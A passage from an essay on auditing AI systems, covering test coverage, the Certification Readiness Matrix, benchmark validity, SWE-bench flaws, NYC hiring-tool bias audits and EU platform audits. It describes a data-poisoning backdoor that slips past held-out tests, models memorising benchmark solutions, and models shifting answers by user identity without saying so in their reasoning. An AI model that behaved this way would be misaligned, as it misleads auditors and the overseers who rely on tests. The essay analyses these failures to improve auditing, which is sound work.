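With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 words, far more than anyone could test. The delivery program also accepts too many orders to test, but a tester can see in the code that all orders below €50 follow the same path, so a few of them can represent the rest. A tester can't assume that a learned model treats similar inputs alike, because changes that seem irrelevant can alter its output. UK AISI tested whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variance in the responses, and the choice of model only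 10–18%. An auditor who used a single wording could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

For a bounded task, the best available approach combines random sampling from the application domain with a structured search for weak points. Carmakers describe the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive, and call this its operational design domain. Mock and colleagues describe extending the idea to other fields. For a pedestrian detector, a tester might list five kinds of weather, four levels of light, four distances and six kinds of clothing, which gives 480 combinations. Testing all of them could reveal that the detector misses people in dark coats in heavy rain, a situation that a random sample might rarely include. If 480 tests are too many, the tester can cover every pair of conditions with far fewer, though at least 30. However, the search finds only faults that involve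 the listed conditions, so it would not test for pedestrians pushing bicycles if nobody had thought to list them.

### Behaviour that depends on training data

Two systems with identical code can behave differently if they learned from different data, so an auditor cannot determine a model's behaviour from its code alone. Berghoff and colleagues warn that inconsistent or manipulated data can have serious consequences.

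Suppose someone adds 50 false records to the vendor's 50,000 applications. Each false record contains the same unusual phrase and a note that the recruiter invited the applicant. The model may learn to give a high score to anyone who uses the phrase. If the vendor sets aside 10,000 applications at random for testing, about ten of the false records will be among them, and the test will count the model's high scores for them as correct.

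The auditor therefore needs to examine the data as well as the model. The auditor can check where each batch of data came from, who could alter it, and whether any phrase predicts the outcome suspiciously well. For example, if recruiters normally invite one applicant in ten, a phrase stands out when all 50 applicants who used it were invited. These checks require access to the training data, and the auditor could still miss a manipulation spread thinly over many common words.

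### Inner workings that people cannot read

When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code. Nobody can trace a neural network's faults to particular parameters in the same way, which restricts the criteria an auditor can apply. "The model must not use the applicant's postcode" is a clear requirement, but an auditor cannot check it by reading the parameters. Removing the postcode from the application is not enough, because a school's name may reveal the same neighbourhood.

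One response is to build models that people can understand. Berghoff and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system inspired by the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A very small network determines whether the car steers left or right, and its designers can explain in detail how it works. But its inputs are 32 values that a conventional image-processing network computes from the camera picture, and the explanation doesn't cover that step.

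For biometric systems, the white paper suggests "feature checks", in which the auditor finds out which features influence a decision and whether they are plausible. A face recognition system that relies on the photo's background would fail this check even if all its matches in the test were correct. The method's weakness is that a misleading feature may also look plausible.

### The Certification Readiness Matrix

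The white paper by Berghoff and colleagues came out of an October 2021 workshop organised by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV association of technical inspection companies, and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). Berghoff and colleagues proposed a "Certification Readiness Matrix" to track how much of an AI system experts knew how to audit. One dimension covers the phases of a system's life and its embedding in an organisation, a use case and the physical world, and the other covers seven aspects of the system. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability).

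The matrix shows the highest score in each cell among the applications presented in the workshop's ten talks. If one application earned an 8 and the rest a 1, the cell would show an 8, so the matrix describes the best case rather than normal practice. The scores were also rough estimates based on the authors' experience and intuition. The authors warned readers not to overrate them and planned to work out proper scoring requirements within a year.

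The general order is still informative. Traceability and risk management ranked as the most auditable aspects because auditors could adapt methods they already used elsewhere. The table compares this early ranking with later developments.

| Aspect | Auditability in 2022 | Developments since |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | High | The EU's AI Act requires documentation and activity tracking for high-risk systems |
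| Risk management | High | Certifiers can audit management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Performance | Partly high | Statistical tests exist for bounded tasks, but popular tests of general-purpose models have worn out |
| Security | Low | Public competitions produce millions of attacks, without an accepted pass mark |
| Safety | Low | A draft European standard requires test plans but sets no acceptable level of risk |
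| Robustness | Low | Providers of high-risk systems must document measures and thresholds |
| Interpretability and explainability | Low | Probes of a model's internal values detect familiar kinds of lie well and unfamiliar ones much worse |

Auditors have more tools than in 2022, but most firm requirements still concern records and procedures. The matrix also left out bias, data privacy and human oversight, so even high scores throughout would not have shown that auditors could check everything that matters.

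### Changes after the audit

Drift can make a system stop meeting a criterion even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a model gives applicants higher scores for careful wording, which used to be a sign of a careful person. Once applicants begin to write with chatbots, almost every application is carefully worded, and the scores become less useful. Monitoring for new kinds of input might not reveal the problem, because the applications may look like the good ones from earlier years, even though their wording is now a weaker sign of a careful applicant. Applicants may also adapt to the model itself, for instance by collecting cheap certificates once they learn that certificates raise the score.

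AI agents make criteria even harder to specify because they can start further agents and do not always act the same way in the same situation. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that occasional audits based on documents cannot keep pace with such agents. They propose an approach modelled on computer security, where companies moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of their controls. Software would repeatedly test each claim about a system, record a pass or a failure, and combine the results into an overall status for the system and the organisation.

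Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks, including ALTAI and NIST's, and found that the frameworks relied on documents and lacked automation and continuous monitoring. They judged their own framework ready for the task, but they had designed the benchmark they used to judge it.

Frequent testing also increases the number of false alarms, just as repeated attempts increase the number of wrong passes. If a vendor tests an unchanged, adequate model every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Requiring stronger evidence of a decline reduces that chance, but the vendor then needs more cases each week to detect a real decline. The software would also not detect that recruiters had stopped questioning the rankings.

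As a practical compromise, the audit report can list the events that end its validity, such as a new version, a new type of job, or a change in the mix of applications that exceeds a set amount. Automatic checks can detect most of these events, and the auditor returns when one occurs.

### Models with no defined domain

All these answers work best when someone can say what the system is for. A foundation model is trained on very broad data, and other developers adapt it to many tasks. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to describe such a model's possible inputs systematically. Developers therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, instead of targeted tests. Risk analysis is also difficult, because the same model might write birthday greetings for one customer and summarise medical letters for another.

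Mock and colleagues propose auditing the application built on the model. A hospital that wants summaries of medical letters can define the kinds of letter, work out the harm from an omitted allergy, and set a maximum rate of such omissions. The foundation model is then one component of the product under test. They consider such audits especially urgent because people can build these services so quickly that they may skip quality assurance. They expect the foundation model's provider to cooperate with an audit of the model itself only under pressure from regulators or the market.

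This is the best approach for an application with a clear purpose, but it cannot help with a chatbot sold for whatever its customers want to do. Much of the evidence about such products comes from benchmarks, so what the benchmarks measure matters a great deal.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. If a test called "mathematical reasoning" contains only problems that a model has already seen with their answers, it measures memory, and a high score is weak evidence of reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, gives the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result does not predict how well a model will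 handle large ones.

About 78% of the benchmark papers reviewed defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 29 reviewers agreed only moderately when two assessed the same paper, but many papers clearly lacked evidence of validity.

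Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks after checking the quality of the results. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this similarity as a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). For n models without ties, it is

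ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one bias test, and 3rd, 5th, 1st, 4th and 2nd on another. The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = −0.3. A buyer who chose by the first test would get a model that is only average on the second.

Desai and colleagues found that many pairs of safety benchmarks on the same subject, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, had near-zero or negative correlations. By contrast, tests of knowledge correlated with tests of reasoning about as strongly as tests within each group correlated with one another, so the different names may not stand for different abilities.

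Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of bias, can also depend on how well a model reasons. One question mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text does not say. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

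A low correlation does not prove that a test is bad, since "bias" can legitimately mean several things. General ability may also raise scores on both BBQ and reasoning tests, and the analysis did not control for it. But an auditor cannot assume that two tests are interchangeable because they share a name. It would be safer to name the criterion after the task, for example "says that the answer is unknown when the text does not give it", and to argue separately that doing this indicates low bias.

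### How a coding test wore out

Even tests of programming ability can contain faulty problems, although programming seems easier to test than other abilities because a program either works or fails. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code so that it passes every hidden test. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers helped select the problems, and three of them reviewed each one. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems were still faulty.

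Such errors hardly mattered while models failed most of the sound problems too. As models improved, the faulty problems made up a growing share of the remaining failures. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious faults. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so if no model could honestly solve any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not much above the best result at the time.

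In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. A model trained on the original solution could reproduce the name. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test because it had begun to penalise good solutions and reward memorisation.

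OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. This is possible because some of the hidden tests were too lenient rather than too strict. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

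Even a sound task may measure less than a buyer assumes. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain describe SWE-bench Verified as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of three of the projects reviewed code that had passed the automatic tests and that they would have rejected many of the changes. Only four maintainers took part, covering 95 of the 500 problems, but the exact rejection rate matters little to the objection that code can pass the tests without being good enough to use.

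The result also depends on how the tester runs the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools and raised the limits on how much text a model could process, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. If an audit required 77%, the choice of settings could decide whether the model passed.

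Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and in October 2026 it launched a programme of benchmark reviews (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Such reviews help an auditor choose a test, but a sound test may still leak later. An audit criterion based on a benchmark should therefore have an expiry date, and someone should check a sample of both the passes and the failures by hand.

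### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

Test results can also vary with the apparent identity of the tester. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of this effect. They gave Claude models the same questions while changing the user's name, e-mail address and background. Some real tools pass such details to the model. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's e-mail address in the model's input.

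The researchers used 280 identities, split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general population. For each identity, they gave the model about 100 items in each of four tasks: predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a request that might be harmful.

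The average differences were small. With well-known people in AI, the model's stated confidence that it would do as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general population. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and the model treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought such treatment, and think the differences are almost certainly an accident of training.

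They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two models stated lower confidence for Askell, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. In a full repeat on one other model, GLM-5.2, the average shifts were similar, but different people produced the largest ones. An auditor therefore cannot simply keep a list of names to avoid.

Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether the user's identity affected its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning records. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their answers still shifted.

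For most test results, a shift of one or two points matters less than question wording or test settings, but it could still decide a close result. Many safety tests also use invented people and companies, which may not trigger behaviour that real names do. The effect seems to depend on the type of question. In pilot tests, Zhong and colleagues found no effect on several tasks with fairly objective answers, such as judging whether a record showed cheating. It is therefore less of a concern for an auditor who counts correct answers than for one who asks a model to assess itself or grade other work. Precise instructions may help with grading, since three of four detailed marking schemes closed the gap.

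The auditor can repeat part of the test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and report the range of results. At a minimum, the auditor should state what information about the tester was available to the model.

### Sampling ordinary use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone. They must also find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to be under observation. One way would be to examine a random selection of real conversations. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced, because such sampling does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

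Steinhardt is right that sampling can miss faults. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 conversations has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000, and a fault that depends on a feature released next month cannot appear in it. To find such faults, an auditor has to construct situations that customers have not yet created.

But this does not answer Chiodo's concern about whether a model behaves in use as it did in the test. Real conversations are the most direct evidence of that. If a chatbot discloses that it is an AI in 90% of test conversations but in only 70% of comparable real ones, the auditor knows that the test overstates how often it discloses this in use, even without knowing why. Auditors therefore need constructed tests to look for new problems and samples of ordinary use to check the tests. To get those samples, they need the company's cooperation and a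 lawful way to read what its customers wrote.

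## Who writes the criteria and what followed in practice

A law can compel a company to cooperate with an auditor, but someone still has to write the audit criteria. Legislatures, audited companies, public agencies and standards bodies have all done so. New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's rules for large online platforms have led to published audits, which researchers have compared with the rules' aims. There is much less public evidence about Germany's criteria catalogue for cloud-based AI or the European standards for the AI Act.

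### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the law took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or to decide whom to promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no earlier law anywhere had required published bias audits of commercial systems.

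The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. Under the main one, which appears in American Legal Publishing's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor of a tool that selects applicants must calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio. The impact ratio is

a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

and the auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

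Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A (30%) and 90 of 225 from group B (40%). Group A's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. A tool that selects 6 of 20 from A and 8 of 20 from B has the same ratio, but the smaller sample is much weaker evidence of a problem, because selecting one more person from A would raise the ratio to 0.88, compared with only 0.76 in the larger sample.

A statistician can work out how often chance would produce such a gap if the tool favoured neither group. For the larger sample, the usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

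z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.353 × 0.647 × (1/200 + 1/225)) = 2.15

Here 0.353 is the selection rate for both groups together, and 0.647 is the share of applicants the tool rejected. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For the smaller sample, the figure is 74% under Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of selecting 14 people out of 40.

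An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.58 to 0.98 in the larger sample, compared with 0.32 to 1.77 in the smaller one. The larger sample is therefore good evidence that the tool favours group B, but it does not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8, the limit in the four-fifths rule.

The law does not set 0.8 or any other ratio as a pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination still apply. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that the city's own guidance confirms employers need not act on the outcome of an audit. The council apparently expected publicity to discourage the use of biased tools. Wright and colleagues explain the reasoning that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would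 buy fairer ones to avoid losing applicants.

For tools that give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This rate can miss differences in whose applications recruiters read. If a model scores 500 applicants from group A and 1,500 from group B, and half of each group scores above the median, both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1. But if recruiters read only the top 100 applications, and 10 of those come from A and 90 from B, they read 2% of A's applications and 6% of B's, a ratio of 0.33. A scoring-rate audit would not have to report this difference.

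### Lam and colleagues' criteria for a bias audit

The formula specifies only the last step of the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit can even leave out certain periods of historical data if the summary discloses this.

Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, set out to turn the law into criteria an auditor could apply. Their "criterion audit" is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another normative framework. Each criterion must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. They also want the criteria to be public, the auditors to have standard training, and at least part of the results to be published.

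They began with the decisions that someone has to make before dividing one rate by another, and wrote a criterion for each:

- *The tool.* If it has several automated parts, the auditee must define which of them the analysis covers.
- *The data.* The auditee must justify its choice of dataset, and explain why it used test data if it did not use records of real applicants.
- *The favourable outcome.* An invitation to an interview and a job offer can give different selection rates, so the auditee must say why it counted one and not the other.
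- *The settings.* If employers can adjust the tool, the auditee must disclose which settings affect the outcome and which ones it used for the analysis.
- *The result.* The auditee must report the uncertainty of each ratio and explain any ratio below 0.8.
- *Statistical significance.* The auditee must use a z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones.

The last two criteria would distinguish between the two results of 0.75 described above. They don't set a pass mark, though, because an auditee can satisfy the criterion on low ratios by justifying those ratios.

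Lam and colleagues added two sections that the law does not require. The governance section requires that someone at the auditee be accountable for the risk of bias, have influence over product changes, and have carried out these duties before the audit started. The risk assessment section requires the auditee to have identified and evaluated risks of bias, including from the point of view of the people affected. These sections can also improve the statistics. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the selection rate takes account of that. Asking this about the ranking model would reveal the gap in the top 100, which can't be seen from the median.

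In this version of the criterion audit, the auditee does the calculations and the auditor verifies them, for instance by watching the auditee repeat one. This saves time, but Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. They all worked for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, so their criteria reflect both practical experience and a commercial interest. They also point out that employers in this market can shop around for a lenient auditor, and that an auditor who asks for more than the legal minimum risks losing customers. Criteria stricter than the law, however sensible, will therefore spread slowly unless a regulator adopts them.

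### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had published both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters treat a ranking model's score as one of several equally weighted factors does not need an audit, even if another employer using the same model does. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters weigh a score. An employer without a report might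 have no such tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers such as shops and warehouses. But the main finding does not depend on the sample, because the definition creates the same difficulty for every employer.

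The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win far more in a discrimination case.

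Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with nine out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. But it shows that some employers published unfavourable results.

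Gerchick and colleagues also found that auditors had applied the formula in different ways. No ratio can exceed 1 if the highest selection rate is always the denominator, yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose the selection rates are 50% in a very small group, 40% in group B and 30% in group A. Group A's ratio is 0.75 if the auditor leaves the small group out of the comparison and 0.6 if the auditor includes it.

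The audit data were a greater problem. Of the audit reports, 75% used records of real applicants and 16% used test data, which the rules allow if there are too few records. In some of the reports that used test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so those audits did not test the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer.

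In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants of unknown group might all belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

For example, if a tool selects 45 of 100 known applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 0.9. If another 20 applicants did not state their group and all belong to A, A's selection rate could be anywhere from 45/120 to 65/120, and the ratio anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08. Calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were distributed like the others, the share fell to 28%, which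 is a fairer guide to the uncertainty.

The rules also let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exemption has a statistical reason, as the example of 6 out of 20 shows, but an auditor could publish these groups' counts with a warning instead.

### The state comptroller's review

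The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

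The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication. The two public bodies thus reached very different results when applying the same rules to the same documents. This does not mean that half the companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company may account for several. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

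The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. The first two refusals are hard to defend because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, so a low number of complaints is not evidence that employers comply.

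Both accounts of the review come from firms with a commercial reason to stress the risk of stricter enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the most common auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The two accounts still agree on the main figures.

### Audits against the platforms' own benchmarks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Many of their duties under the Act concern algorithms, including recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos a user sees. Platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health or elections, but the Act gives little detail on what would be enough.

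*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Before the auditor starts work, the platform must hand over a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to assert or monitor its compliance. A compliance benchmark is the platform's own statement of what counts as meeting a legal duty. The auditor then bases the audit criteria on this information, though the platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

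For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks on that benchmark, the auditor must choose "positive with comments". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. All conclusions require reasonable assurance, and an auditor who cannot reach it must explain why.

Suppose a platform must offer a setting that users can reach easily, and its benchmark is that they need no more than five taps. The auditor finds it takes five but thinks two would be more reasonable. The auditor still gives a positive conclusion, with a comment that five is too many. A reader who sees only the conclusion will learn that the platform complied, but will have to look up the benchmark to find out what it complied with.

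There are good reasons to let platforms write the first version of the criteria. A marketplace, a search engine and a video app carry different risks, and a company's engineers know its systems better than outsiders do. When the first audits began, there were no settled benchmarks to copy. A written benchmark also commits the platform to a position that others can criticise, and auditors' comments can lead to a stricter benchmark the next year. The Commission can reject the platform's interpretation and impose a fine. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which is critical of the audits, also warns that rigid standards might not adapt to different platforms and changing algorithms.

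These arguments depend on auditors challenging weak benchmarks and on the Commission reading the comments. The first audits give some reason to doubt that either happens.

### Undefined terms and recommender systems

Solarova and colleagues examined the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024, and compared how the auditors had checked the same duties on each platform. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and KPMG audited TikTok.

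An undefined term can decide the result of an audit. For example, the Act bars platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, but it does not define reasonable certainty. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram took it to mean the user's stated age, so a 13-year-old who enters an adult's date of birth counts as an adult. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform categorised minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but the public report gives neither an accuracy figure nor a description of how they checked it. Solarova and colleagues also cite research that found similar gaps in other duties, where nobody had defined "plain and intelligible language" or the "most significant" criteria of a recommender system.

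The checks on recommender systems also differed. Users must be able to choose and change their preferred option when a platform offers several, and at least one option must not rely on profiling.

| Platform | What the auditors reported about users' options | Evidence that the options had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | They compared recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the options influenced the system's main parameters | Some, but no measure of how large the effect was |
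| Facebook and Instagram | They found that users could reach the options directly and easily and change them at any time | None described in the passages that the researchers quote |
| TikTok | They could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes made to the systems during the period | The auditors could not confirm an appropriate effect for the whole period |

TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they acknowledged such limits, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues see this as a sign that the audits are inconsistent. That is plausible, but TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that KPMG audited, so the comparison cannot show whether KPMG was stricter or TikTok's records were worse. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe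 better tests.

One proposal is for auditors to simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. For example, an auditor could create 50 accounts that watch football and 50 that watch cookery, then switch all of them to the platform's option without profiling. If the football accounts still get far more football than the cookery accounts, the option does not do what the platform claims. The auditor would need to repeat the test during the year because the system keeps changing.

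Such a test also avoids relying on the platform's description of its own system, which can be wrong. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only whether users receive an explanation would have passed this feature.

The Commission's rules already allow auditors to run tests in simulated environments and on live systems, but require these tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. An auditor who is easily satisfied can therefore skip them.

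### How X changed auditors

The duties on systemic risk leave even more open to interpretation. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed the first audits of all 19 platforms and search engines that the Commission initially designated. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Most auditors checked only procedure, such as whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure.

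Platforms must also assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. None of them said that a particular launch should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what "critical impact" means. The platforms therefore kept control of that definition.

The audit of X, formerly Twitter, was the exception. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on parts of the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from data but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. FTI objected that X treated this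 policy purely as a way to reduce risk and did not consider whether it might increase it.

The Commission was already investigating X over these duties. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. Auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok followed this advice, but FTI did not. According to Albert, auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law permits them to withhold a conclusion for this reason. The delegated regulation allows auditors to withhold a conclusion only when they cannot reach reasonable assurance. FTI's report shows that a Commission investigation does not by itself prevent an auditor from examining X's risk assessment.

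X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would interpret the duties differently. For the second round, published in November 2025, X hired another firm, BDO. BDO belongs to the same industry group and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

The sequence does not prove why X changed firms. AliExpress also changed auditors, and some EU audit rules require companies to rotate theirs. But X's audits went from negative conclusions to no conclusion, and nothing in the rules prevented this. A platform that chooses its auditor each year can expect a more lenient report if it knows in advance which firms withhold judgement. A simple remedy would be for the Commission to appoint the new auditor whenever a platform wants to replace one after a negative opinion.

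The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. When Albert wrote, the Commission had not yet decided whether X had also violated its duties on systemic risk.

### AIC4 and the A5 draft

A public agency has no product to defend and can employ specialists. BSI, the German information security agency, published the AIC4 catalogue in 2021 for providers of cloud services that use machine learning. The catalogue builds on C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security, and covers security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. An auditor examines the provider's controls under the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, and customers can use the report to compare services.

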